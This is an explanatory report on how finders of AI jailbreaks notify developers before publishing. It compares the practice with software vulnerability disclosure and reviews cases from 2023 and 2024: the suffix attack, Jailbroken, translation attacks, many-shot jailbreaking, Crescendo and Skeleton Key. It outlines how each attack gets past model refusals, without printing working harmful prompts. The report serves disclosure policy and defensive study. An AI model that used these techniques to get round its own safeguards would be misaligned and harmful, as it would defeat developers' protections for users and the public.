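# Telling AI developers about jailbreaks before publishing them

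## What it means to disclose a jailbreak before publication

Companies that develop AI chatbots train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. People outside these companies keep finding jailbreaks. Some publish them at once, while others tell the developer first and wait days or months before publishing. The practice of telling the developer first comes from computer security, where it has procedures, deadlines and a coordinating body. Much of this is new or missing for AI models.

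A harmless example shows how a jailbreak works. Suppose a school configures a maths tutor to explain methods but never give final answers. A pupil asks for 17 times 24, and the tutor declines and offers to go through the steps. The pupil then asks for a short story in which a shopkeeper adds up the bill for 17 boxes at £24 each. The story ends with the total, £408. The pupil got the answer by typing an ordinary sentence into the ordinary input box, without breaking into anything. The tutor responded differently because the second request looked different, although it asked for the same thing.

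The story trick might work only for sums. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, and *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that testers have found such jailbreaks even in the most advanced models. Jailbreaks can also transfer, meaning that an attack built on one model succeeds against another. In a well-known 2023 attack, academics added a machine-generated suffix to a request. They built the attack on open-weight models, which they could run themselves, and then used it on commercial chatbots. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers that training produces), and its maker cannot recall or update the copies.

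An affected developer is one whose model the attack works on. Advance notice means telling that developer about the attack before it becomes public. The embargo is the period between notice and publication, during which the finder keeps the attack confidential.

### The procedure in software

In software security, this is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines it as telling the public about a flaw only after the finder has reported it to the vendor and the vendor has had enough time to deal with it. In *Expanding Transparency*, a post about its reward programme for reported flaws, Google promises to respond promptly and fix flaws within a sensible time, and in return asks finders for reasonable warning before they publish.

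Many flaws affect several vendors or a vendor that does not answer, and a go-between helps in these cases. The best known is CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has done this work since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. A case that CERT/CC coordinates runs roughly as follows.

1. The finder reports the flaw and asks for help.
2. CERT/CC checks the report and decides whether to take it on. It turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or its staff are short of time. If it accepts, it contacts the vendor, and the embargo runs from that first attempt at contact.
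3. The vendor develops and tests a fix, with CERT/CC's help if necessary. They also warn "downstream" vendors, the companies that build the flawed component into products of their own, and if possible give them the fix privately.
4. The parties settle on a date. One to two weeks ahead of it, CERT/CC sends the draft advisory to the vendor and the finder for comment.
5. On that date CERT/CC, the vendor and often the finder publish advisories that explain the problem and how to get the fix.

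If a vendor does not respond, CERT/CC sends a reminder, tries to alert the downstream vendors, and publishes anyway. The finder accepts CERT/CC's timetable by default but still owns the information and may publish it at any time.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets an embargo of 45 days from the report, whether or not a fix exists. CERT/CC publishes sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the remedy requires a change to a technical standard. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. Until recently it added up to 30 more for users to install a fix, but Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November 2026 that the team would now publish 90 days after the report, whether or not the flaw has been fixed. That period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January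 2028.

Three days later Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shortened its own deadline. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) replaces 90 days with 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on or after 1 January 2027. Both teams reason that AI tools have made it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw during the embargo. Anthropic's deadline applies to flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software. Reports that outsiders send to Anthropic generally fall under a different policy, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

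The deadline exists because vendors and finders want different things. Without one, a vendor can postpone a fix indefinitely, and the finder can only stay silent or publish without warning. CERT/CC describes its 45-day deadline as a balance between the public's need to know and the vendor's need for time. It adds that, in its experience, finders who have no responsible way to disclose a flaw often publish it to pressure the vendor. There is some evidence that fixed deadlines also speed up repairs. Google Project Zero (2019) compared flaws reported in the same target over seven years and observed that one vendor's response had become 40% faster. It also observed that another vendor had doubled the regularity of its security updates. This is the team's own account, and the vendors may have had other reasons to improve. The team did mostly keep to its deadlines, counting 10 extensions in 2,103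 cases.

### Where a jailbreak departs from the pattern

The procedure assumes that a fix will arrive. In software, there is usually a faulty piece of code to replace, although Silvanovich admits that her team often exchanged several messages with a vendor before they agreed whether a flaw was fixed. A developer who learns of a jailbreak can retrain the model on examples of the attack, rewrite its standing instructions, or add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Each of these is a mitigation, a change that makes the attack less successful, but the model can usually still produce the material, and some other wording may still get it out.

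Researchers report jailbreak measurements as rates. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 prompts about harmful subjects, first in plain form and then rewritten with jailbreak techniques, eleven of which entered the results. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. These models gave unsafe responses even without an attack, so "fixed" could not mean "never happens" for them. The team took the techniques from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so developers could already have read about at least some of them.

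Results varied widely around the average. For the three smaller models the increase was about 21 percentage points, while three of the larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. One explanation Maple and colleagues consider is that a model may refuse any prompt that resembles a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. If so, the model is well protected against familiar kinds of attack, but its score is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar ones. The benchmark covers only single messages to open-weight models, so it is a poor guide to how the leading commercial chatbots would do.

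People who work on jailbreaks disagree about how much a developer can do after a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually implement a fix once they know of a jailbreak. They cite Google's position that such problems take long-term work across several disciplines, and respond that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The two views may be closer than they seem, since blocking a known class of attack is different from making a model robust to the next one. An embargo that lasts until the problem is fixed could therefore end within a week or never, depending on which of these counts as a fix.

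Jailbreak mitigations also reach users differently than software fixes do. Software policies often leave time after a fix for users to install it. Anthropic has generally waited 45 days before publishing full technical details, and from January it will wait 30. With a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers, users have nothing to install, and a change can reach all of them at once. With an open-weight model, the wait could be endless, because the developer can release a better version but anyone can keep using the old one.

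Disclosing a jailbreak can also mean notifying several developers. When one software flaw appears in many products, they often share a component that its maker can repair, but a jailbreak that transfers can affect models that competing companies trained separately, with no common supplier to fix them. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes one jailbreak that worked on services from eight companies and another that worked on seven of the eight, with almost the same wording everywhere. CERT/CC notified five companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published on 25 April, so the embargo ranged from 50 days for the first five to 17 for X. The advisory lists Microsoft's Copilot among the affected services but gives no notification date for Microsoft.

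Someone who finds a jailbreak has to write to each company separately unless a go-between passes the report on. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents, run by developers, security coordinators and incident databases. They found that recipients do not pass reports on by default. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know the channels existed, and some developers had two or three addresses for different kinds of report. The reporting forms had between 7 and 53 fields.

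Developers often have no formal channel for jailbreak reports. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for them, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from whatever flaw-reporting programmes they had. The exclusion has some logic under the definition used in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, in which a software vulnerability harms a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A chatbot can give forbidden instructions without leaking customer data or going offline. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, argued similarly in its reply to CERT/CC, calling the report a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. Longpre and colleagues prefer the wider word "flaw", which covers any conditions that let someone violate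 a policy on safety or security.

### Four things to disclose or hold back

Disclosing a jailbreak can mean revealing one or more of four things: that the attack exists, how it works, the prompts that carry it out, and the harmful outputs it produced. Someone who finds a jailbreak may well send all four to the developer and publish only one or two.

The safest thing to reveal about an attack is that it exists. Project Zero tried this with software vulnerabilities. Willis (2025) announced that the team would name the vendor, the product and the deadline about a week after each report, without technical details, and called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Customers and officials would learn from a similar notice about a jailbreak that a model's refusals are unreliable, while attackers would learn little more than that a search is worth the effort.

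Other researchers and developers need to know how an attack works to defend against it. In software, one can usually explain a flaw without releasing the code that exploits it. When CERT/CC introduced its 45-day rule in October 2000, Government Technology reported that CERT/CC would continue to withhold "exploits", the code that shows how to use a flaw. This separation is harder with jailbreaks because they consist of ordinary language. A clear enough description of the trick with the shopkeeper's bill gives readers all they need to use it.

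Working prompts let a developer reproduce an attack and test a mitigation, but they also let anyone else carry out the attack. Maple and colleagues published their results by model, subject and broad type of attack. They reserved the prompts, reusable templates, procedures for rewriting requests, code and detailed settings for auditors and trusted researchers, so ordinary readers cannot check the work.

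Harmful outputs have no close parallel in software. A model may appear to comply but produce nonsense, so the outputs themselves are the best proof that a jailbreak is serious. But correct instructions for a weapon remain dangerous after the developer has blocked the attack that produced them, so an embargo does not make them safer to publish. Some outputs, above all sexual images of children, are also illegal to possess or send to others. Only one of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined told reporters what to do about that material.

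Barton-Cooper and Gleave would draw the line between the second and third items. Full prompts and harmful outputs would stay confidential, but the finder could describe the work at a high level once a mitigation is in place or a set period has passed. The bounty programmes that pay for jailbreak reports do not make this distinction. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's programme forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without consent, and that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers prompts, outputs, findings and correspondence.

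### What kinds of evidence there are

Most of what is known about advance notice comes from case reports, in which a finder, a developer or a coordinator recounts one episode. These reports are the only source for who wrote to whom, when, and what reply they got. But the people and organizations behind them have reputations to protect, and some notices are never written up, including those covered by a non-disclosure agreement. Even a coordinator's account can lack detail. CERT/CC wrote in its 2025 advisory that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services, but the vendor entries contain only one statement, from DeepSeek, and don't describe any changes.

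Audits of published papers partly correct for this selection. An auditor calculates what share of a set of jailbreak papers mention notifying a developer, whereas case reports provide only anecdotes. However, the result depends on what the papers report. A team may have notified a developer without mentioning it, or mentioned it without giving a date or the developer's reply. The audit also excludes people who post jailbreaks on social media.

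To assess whether notifying the developer helped, testers compare an attack's success rate before and after the developer acted. A drop in the rate is hard to attribute to the notice, because developers change their models for many reasons and may have blocked the attack anyway. It also matters whether the tester tried only the original prompts or new variants of them. Grading the responses can introduce errors too. Maple and colleagues found that the language models they used as judges tended to mark safe responses as unsafe.

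The rest is argument, much of it based on analogies with software and much of it made by people with a stake in the outcome. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, so both know the obstacles first-hand and would benefit from the reforms they propose. Developers, by contrast, have an interest in keeping embarrassing findings quiet. Argument can help identify the assumptions behind a given embargo or choice of recipients, such as how soon a second person would find the same jailbreak, but it can't establish how long that would take.

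## Academic teams that notified developers in 2023

In July 2023 a group of academics told several AI companies that jailbreaks could be generated automatically, and apparently published the method within days. The researchers, two of their institutions and several reporters all say the companies heard before the public did, but they disagree about which companies were told and how much those companies had done about it.

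Zou, Wang and colleagues found in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that the suffix attack mentioned in the previous section transferred from open-weight models to ChatGPT, Claude and Bard (Google's chatbot at the time). The first version of the paper has four authors: Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University, and Zifan Wang of the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. They thank Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr for comments on several drafts. The project's website also lists Carlini and Nasr as authors, with Google DeepMind as their affiliation.

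The team had not planned to attack commercial chatbots and learned only partway through the project that OpenAI's ChatGPT was also vulnerable. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, they had jailbroken an open model from Meta and were discussing the result when Wang tried the attack on ChatGPT. They were surprised that it worked.

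The team tried several suffixes in turn on 388 harmful requests and counted the attack as successful if any suffix worked. It succeeded on 86.6% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 66% to Google's PaLM-2. The PaLM-2 figure is somewhat inflated because the team generated eight responses to each request and counted a success if any was harmful. An older Claude model complied with 47.9% of the requests and the newer Claude 2 with 2.1%, although the researchers could sometimes get further with Claude 2 by adding a manual step.

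### A few days' notice

The only evidence on timing is a New York Times article published on Thursday 27 July, the day the paper came out. Metz (2023) reported that the researchers had disclosed their methods to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "earlier in the week", so the embargo lasted four days at most. In the case that CERT/CC coordinated in 2025, the company with the least warning had 17 days.

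The researchers give no date. They write in the paper that they shared "preliminary results" before publishing, so they may have sent an early summary some time before the full methods that Metz mentions. People at Google may also have known sooner, if Carlini and Nasr already worked there when they read the drafts. But commenting on a draft is different from reporting to the people who run Bard, and nobody involved describes the comments as a notice.

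Metz reports that the companies could block the specific suffixes in the paper, and four days seems long enough for that. But the researchers thought that nobody knew how to stop the whole class of attack. If they were right, even a 90-day embargo would have ended without a fix. Kolter told the Times that "there is no obvious solution" and that people could quickly make as many of these attacks as they liked. The researchers compared the problem with similar attacks on image-recognition systems, which remained unsolved after about a decade of work.

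A partial mitigation would still have been useful. Most of the suffixes looked like gibberish, and a few more weeks might have been enough to build and test a filter for such text. The researchers doubted that filters would last. They note in their paper that Claude's chat interface already seemed to have one, that rewording the request appeared to get around it, and that comparable detectors for images had all failed. They may well have been right about determined attackers, but a filter could have stopped someone who copied a suffix from a news story.

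The team apparently did not wait for any mitigation before publishing. On the project's website, Zou and colleagues say that some of the strings shown there will probably stop working "after some time", which suggests that some still worked when the page went up.

### Which companies the team told

The paper describes the recipients in two different ways. Zou and colleagues name OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic in the introduction. In the ethics section, they write that they told the organizations hosting the large closed models they had studied, which would leave out Meta, whose Llama 2 was an open-weight model. The website repeats the narrower description.

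Reporters also left Meta out. Metz names three companies that the researchers contacted, as does Knight (2023) in the magazine WIRED. Metz mentions Meta separately, reporting its argument that releasing its models openly speeds up progress and helps people understand the risks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17* lists all four companies. The Center employed one of the paper's authors, so its list probably comes from the same people as the paper's introduction and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

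The team probably told all four companies, and the shorter lists probably reflect the writers' interest in the closed chatbots that the public used. Or Meta may have heard at a different time from the others. None of these accounts quotes Meta about this. The discrepancy matters for anyone who surveys disclosure practice through ethics sections, because this paper's section alone gives the impression that the team didn't notify Meta, whose open-weight model it had attacked directly.

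Meta was one of several open-weight developers whose models were affected. The team tested the attack on Vicuna, Guanaco, Pythia, Falcon, ChatGLM, MPT and others, and its success rate was close to 100% on several of them. Neither the researchers nor the reporters mention any notice to the groups behind these models. Notice could at least have helped those groups prepare their next releases.

### What the researchers published and kept back

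The researchers put hardly any limit on disclosing the attack's existence and method. The paper sets out the full algorithm and links to the code. They were more careful with the prompts. The paper prints only fragments, which Zou and colleagues say is "to mitigate harm", but the website contains some exact strings. Metz describes the policy as revealing some suffixes and withholding others to prevent widespread misuse, and his article printed one suffix.

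The team cut detailed dangerous instructions from some of the harmful responses. For others, it showed screenshots and referred readers to an appendix for the complete text. The examples on the website are static copies of real responses, and the researchers chose requests they considered vague or indirect enough to do little harm.

Withholding suffixes while releasing the program that makes them would have left fewer strings for people who only wanted one to copy. But anyone with a suitable computer and the skill to run research code could still make new ones, which no company would have on its blocklist.

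Zou and colleagues accepted that the material could help people misuse chatbots, but gave several reasons for publishing it in full. The techniques were straightforward to implement, similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and any dedicated team would eventually have found this one. People had also been sharing handmade jailbreaks widely, so one more would add little harm for the time being. The researchers expected the danger to grow as companies let language models act on their own, and they wanted the weakness known before then. Fredrikson added in Carnegie Mellon's announcement that understanding how to mount an attack is often the first step towards a strong defence, and that many of the defences proposed for image classifiers build directly on the attacks.

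The claim that others would have found the attack is the hardest to assess, and the paper contains evidence on both sides. It stresses that earlier attempts to automate jailbreaks had mostly failed. In one test on an open-weight model, the new attack produced the target text in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for the best existing method. The paper attributes the gain to carefully combining known techniques. So the attack was not obvious enough for other specialists to have managed it already. But the paper also suggests that nobody had done so because earlier researchers had concentrated on simpler problems, such as fooling text classifiers, and models powerful enough to be worth attacking in this way had only just arrived. If so, others would soon have had the same motive and tools.

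These reasons, if sound, support publishing at some point, but they do not explain why the companies should have had days of notice instead of weeks. The argument about existing jailbreaks even favors a short delay, because if the attack added little to the immediate danger, the public had little to lose by waiting.

### How the companies responded

All three companies that Metz names gave him statements. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's interim head of policy and societal impacts, said the company was researching ways to thwart attacks like these and that there was "more work to be done". Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman for OpenAI, said the company appreciated the disclosure and was consistently working to make its models more robust. Elijah Lawal, a spokesman for Google, said the company had built important guardrails into Bard, "like the ones posited by this research", and would keep improving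 them.

TechRadar's *AI chatbots like ChatGPT could be security nightmares* relays similar replies to WIRED. OpenAI and Google said they were looking into the findings, and Sellitto called resistance to such prompts an active area of research. OpenAI's thanks are evidence from the recipient that a notice arrived, but none of the three statements identifies a change that a company made in response.

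Knight reports that each of the three companies blocked the exploits in the paper but had not worked out how to stop such attacks in general. The Center for AI Safety says more vaguely that the companies had taken "preliminary measures". It includes Meta among them, although Meta could not update the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded.

Kolter then sent WIRED some new strings that worked on both ChatGPT and Bard, and said that he and his colleagues had thousands. This would be expected if the companies had blocked particular strings but not the method for generating them. It also indicates that the team still had working attacks it could have shared with the developers. None of the accounts mentions whether it did.

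### Notices from Berkeley and Brown

Earlier the same month, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), of the University of California, Berkeley, had published *Jailbroken*, a more general study of why jailbreaks work. They argued that safety training fails for two reasons. A model's training to follow instructions can conflict with its training to refuse, and its training to refuse may not cover every kind of input it can understand. They tested 30 methods on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. For each of 32 harmful prompts from the companies' own safety tests, at least one method worked on GPT-4 and at least one on Claude v1.3.

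They describe more steps in notifying developers than the suffix team does. Before submitting the paper, they sent preliminary results to OpenAI and Anthropic and received an acknowledgement. They then "further coordinated" with both companies before releasing it. No other company's models were attacked in the study, so they notified every developer whose models they attacked.

The paper does not give dates but allows a rough estimate. Anthropic announced Claude v1.3 on 18 April 2023, so if the preliminary results covered that model, the companies had about three months at most. The paper also does not explain what the coordination involved. It could have meant agreeing on a publication date, letting the companies read a draft, removing material at their request, or telling them when the paper would appear.

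Wei and colleagues were also more restrictive about prompts. They printed examples of their simpler attacks, using a mild request about vandalizing a road sign, but for the strongest ones they left out the prompts and explained only conceptually how they had built them. They intended this to make misuse harder "while the issues we highlight are resolved". This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that jailbreaks may be inherent in the way companies train their models and that larger models won't solve the problem. If so, the issues might never be resolved, and the reason for withholding the prompts would never go away. Their decision would make more sense if they had a more modest aim, such as slowing down imitators until the companies had dealt with the particular attacks.

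In October, a team at Brown University reported a much simpler jailbreak. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) found that GPT-4 often answered harmful requests translated into low-resource languages, which have little training data. It gave on-topic responses to fewer than 1% of 520 harmful requests in English, but when the researchers tried each request in four low-resource languages, at least one translation succeeded 79% of the time.

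Yong and colleagues say they shared their findings with OpenAI before releasing the paper. They don't say when, and they don't mention a reply. ITPro reported in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT* that OpenAI had not answered its request for comment before publication, but this doesn't show how OpenAI treated the researchers. OpenAI was the only recipient they named, as GPT-4 was the only model they had tested. They left it to future work to find out whether other developers' models had the same weakness. If so, those developers presumably learned of it when the paper was released.

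Yong and colleagues' argument for full disclosure resembles the suffix team's, but the facts support it better. The attack required only a public translation service, which charged two US cents per 1,000 characters. They argued that people intent on misuse would discover it anyway, because earlier work had shown that safety training fails to extend to unfamiliar inputs. This work included *Jailbroken*, which had mentioned translation as one way to disguise a request. Its disclosure in July thus supported the argument in October that there was little left to conceal. Yong and colleagues also note that two other papers presented similar findings shortly after theirs. This shows that several people were close to the same discovery at about the same time, though it doesn't prove that criminals would have been as quick as academics.

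### What the papers leave out

The table sets out what each team put on record.

| Paper | Who received notice | When | Reply | What the team withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | OpenAI, Anthropic | Before submission, with further contact before release | Acknowledgement from both | Prompts for the strongest attacks |
| Zou and colleagues | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic | Before publication | None in the paper | Complete prompts, some dangerous passages in outputs |
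| Yong and colleagues | OpenAI | Before release | None in the paper | Nothing specified |

There is little reason to doubt that all three teams notified someone. Each named at least one company that could have contradicted it, and OpenAI publicly confirmed the disclosure of the suffix attack. The only evidence of disclosure for the low-resource languages paper is the researchers' own sentence, so readers have to take that claim slightly more on trust.

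It is much harder to tell what the companies received, because none of the teams reproduces its message or specifies whether it included working prompts, a draft of the paper or only a summary. A company with working prompts could have started on a mitigation the same day, while one with only a summary would first have had to rebuild the attack, which could have used up most of a four-day embargo. The papers also don't identify who at each company received the notice, so readers can't distinguish a message to an acquaintance on the research staff from a report to a security team.

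None of the three papers describes a change that a developer made in response. The Brown team reran some of the Berkeley team's attacks on a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Three of the simpler attacks had worked on 22% to 34% of prompts in the Berkeley tests and now worked on 0.2% to 12%. The Brown team suggests that OpenAI may have introduced safeguards against some of the attacks. But the two teams used different sets of harmful requests, and without the date of the Berkeley notice, it is unclear whether OpenAI made the June version before or after receiving it. The success rate of a jailbreak that the Berkeley team had taken from a public sharing website in April fell by less, from 75% to 56%. That jailbreak was still the site's most popular prompt in September.

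## AI companies that warned their competitors in 2024

AI companies found three prominent jailbreaks that were published in 2024. Anthropic published many-shot jailbreaking on 2 April. Researchers at Microsoft released a paper on Crescendo the same day, and Microsoft published a full account of Skeleton Key on 26 June. All three attacks worked on models from several developers, and both companies say they warned other developers before publishing. Unlike the academics at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Brown, the companies had their own products to protect and were reporting to competitors.

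### Anthropic's briefing on many-shot jailbreaking

Many-shot jailbreaking fills a very long prompt with invented examples of an AI assistant answering harmful requests, and the model then follows the pattern. The attack became practical during 2023, when developers increased the amount of text a model could take in at once from about the length of an essay to that of several novels.

Anthropic reported in *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the post that announced the attack, that it had briefed other AI developers in advance and shared the details in confidence with many researchers at universities and competing companies. It didn't name any of them or say when it told them, so the embargo could have lasted days or months.

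The accompanying paper, *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, gives some idea of which developers needed to know. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) made the attack work on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2, and Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral. They had less evidence about the competitors' models than about Claude. They tried requests about weapons and disinformation on Claude 2.0, but compared the five models only on yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy. A competitor that received these results would still have had to run its own tests to learn how much dangerous material its model would produce.

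Google is a borderline case. Anil and colleagues name Google DeepMind among the companies whose models accepted inputs long enough to make the attack feasible, but they left its models out of the comparison because those models did not provide the probabilities needed for the measurements. Nobody had therefore shown that the attack worked on Google's models, although Google had good reason to want a briefing. Anthropic has not said whether it briefed Google.

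### Why Anthropic published

Anthropic gives four reasons for going public. It wanted a fix as soon as possible, and hoped that more people would work on one if they knew about the problem. Its own researchers had trained models to resist the attack, but this only raised the number of examples an attacker needed. Anil and colleagues hoped that others would develop a theory of why the attack works and base a mitigation on it. Such research is hard to do under an embargo, because it could take years and come from people nobody would think to brief.

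The company also pointed to its confidential briefings and said it wanted developers and researchers to share exploits like this one openly. The complaint that publication caught competitors unprepared does not apply to those the company briefed. But the briefings are a weak reason to publish, since a company can tell its competitors about an attack without publishing it.

Another reason was that the attack was simple. Earlier papers had studied versions with fewer examples, and long inputs were attracting attention, so Anthropic thought that somebody else would soon find the attack or already had. The history of Crescendo makes this more believable. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud service Azure, said in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Mark Russinovich Talks Jailbreaks* (2024) that he and a colleague, Ronen Eldan, had each found that attack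 independently. Both were testing GPT-4 for Microsoft, so this is weaker evidence than a discovery by two strangers would be. But it suggests that different people can easily find the same jailbreak when it takes only ordinary language and some persistence.

Finally, Anthropic judged that the models of 2024 did not yet pose "truly catastrophic risks" but that later ones might, so it was better to work on jailbreaks early. Anil and colleagues add that few organizations were yet using language models in defence, healthcare or infrastructure. They conclude that the benefits of disclosing new jailbreaks "currently" outweigh the risk that people will use them. Because this argument depends on the state of AI in 2024, a company that found a similar attack on a much more capable model would have to weigh the risks again.

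### Three months' notice of Crescendo

The Crescendo jailbreak leads a model towards forbidden material through a series of harmless-looking messages that build on the model's replies. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, describe their notice in more detail than any of the 2023 teams did. They reported the attack to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and their own employer, Microsoft, and delayed publication for three months. They sent handmade examples and a program that automates the attack, and offered to help with mitigations. They confirmed that the companies had received the report, in some cases by contacting several people at the same company.

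The program was especially useful because a company could use it to generate new variants of the attack and test a mitigation against them. Three months was about as long as Project Zero gave vendors to fix software flaws at the time, whereas the companies had the full method of the suffix attack for at most four days before publication.

Russinovich and colleagues say that none of the companies complained or asked for a delay, and that one, which they don't name, worked with them to improve its filters. The lack of complaints could mean that the companies had enough time, or that they did not expect a longer wait to help. Russinovich seems to think that a longer wait wouldn't help with jailbreaks in general. He said on the podcast that the weakness "can't be fixed" because it is inherent in the way today's models work, and that all the models he had tested with Crescendo were still susceptible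 in June.

Russinovich and Salem (2025) wrote in a later article, *Crescendo*, that the notice went out three months before publication. The paper by Russinovich and colleagues first appeared online on 2 April 2024, which would date the notice to around the start of January. Russinovich recalled trying the attack on all the major models over the Christmas holidays, so he and his colleagues would have reported it almost immediately. But he also said that Ahmed Salem joined them after those tests and then built the program. Either Salem built the program within days, the team sent it after the first reports, or the three months ended after 2 April.

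In its own account, posted on 11 April, Microsoft wrote that it had "quickly" shared its findings with other vendors so that they could determine whether they were affected. It did not name the vendors or mention three months, but it said they knew about the potential impact and were concentrating on protecting their own platforms.

The researchers tested the attack by hand on ten forbidden tasks with seven models: GPT-4, two versions each of Gemini and Claude, Llama 2 and Llama 3. It failed only once, on Gemini Ultra, although a filter caught Gemini Pro's output in two cases. The two Llama models were open-weight, so Meta could mitigate the attack only in later releases.

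Russinovich and colleagues then published almost everything. Their paper explains the method, includes examples and links to complete conversations, and they released the program as part of PyRIT, Microsoft's free toolkit for testing AI systems. The Berkeley team had withheld the prompts for its strongest attacks. The Microsoft researchers argued that developers had focused on single-message attacks, and that a ready-made tool would help them test new models and find quick fixes.

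Withholding the code for many-shot jailbreaking might not have achieved much. Anthropic didn't release it, and its researchers had used an unreleased model to prepare the examples. Russinovich and colleagues still rebuilt the attack from the paper to compare it with their own, and found another way to prepare the examples. The rebuilt attack worked at least once on 43 of 50 harmful tasks with GPT-4. They were experts with access to expensive models, so this doesn't show that a casual user could have done the same.

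### Skeleton Key and the talk at Build

Skeleton Key is a jailbreak that gets a model to add a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing to give them. Microsoft revealed it in stages, and its *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* is the main source for reconstructing them.

- **April to May 2024:** Microsoft tested the attack and found that it worked on seven models from six companies: Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere.
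- **Late May:** Russinovich mentioned it at Build, Microsoft's annual conference for developers, under the name Master Key.
- **19 June:** He explained it on Microsoft's podcast.
- **26 June:** Microsoft published the full post under the new name. ITPro's *Microsoft warns 'Skeleton Key' can crack popular AI models for dangerous outputs* supplies this date.

The seven models were Llama 3, Gemini Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus and Command R Plus. Microsoft reports that all of them complied fully with requests on subjects including explosives, biological weapons and self-harm, which makes Skeleton Key a universal jailbreak. The older GPT-4 mostly resisted it.

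Microsoft says that it shared the research with the affected vendors, presumably all six companies, "before publication". It does not say whether "publication" means the post or the talk at Build. A company that heard from Microsoft on 10 June, for example, would have had 16 days' notice before the post, but Microsoft would have first mentioned the attack in public more than two weeks earlier.

Russinovich's talk ended the embargo if he showed how the attack worked. If he told the audience only that such an attack existed, the method stayed confidential, and the talk resembled the early alerts that Project Zero now issues for software flaws. Microsoft says only that the talk covered the technique "briefly".

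On the podcast, Russinovich described the attack in enough detail for a listener to try it, and named models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic on which it had worked. The embargo was therefore over by 19 June, a week before the post that Microsoft presented as its disclosure.

Russinovich said that he stumbled on the attack one Sunday evening while experimenting with Llama 3, which Meta released on 18 April. Unless Microsoft had the model early, other companies could have had at most about five weeks' notice before Build, 62 days before the podcast and 69 days before the post. All three periods are shorter than the three months that Russinovich and his colleagues say they allowed for Crescendo.

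Microsoft's early mentions of Skeleton Key may have done little harm. The companies it warned may have agreed to them or already put mitigations in place, and the trade press reported the attack mainly after the full post. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Details ‘Skeleton Key’ AI Jailbreak Technique* noted the earlier mention at Build without treating it as a problem. Still, when CERT/CC coordinates a case, the parties agree on a date and publish together. Microsoft revealed Skeleton Key at its own conference and on its own podcast and website, and it has not said whether the other companies influenced those dates.

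### What a developer gains by telling its rivals

A developer that finds a jailbreak can protect its own product before anyone else knows about it. By the time their posts appeared, Anthropic had put some mitigations in place on its systems, and Microsoft had updated its Copilot assistants and the filters on its cloud service. A developer could also delay warning competitors until its own mitigation was ready, which would leave them exposed for longer. There is no sign that either company did this, but neither has published the dates that would rule it out.

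Developers also have contacts that outsiders lack. While Microsoft was preparing Bing Chat in early 2023, its testers were finding new ways to jailbreak GPT-4 every few days, according to The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast. The Bing team added mitigations and passed the findings to OpenAI, Microsoft's partner and supplier. Most of those reports presumably never became public, so the three cases from 2024 are probably a small and unusual part of what AI companies tell each other. Even the Crescendo team, which included Azure's technology chief, sometimes had to contact several people at one company, so an unknown researcher could expect more trouble.

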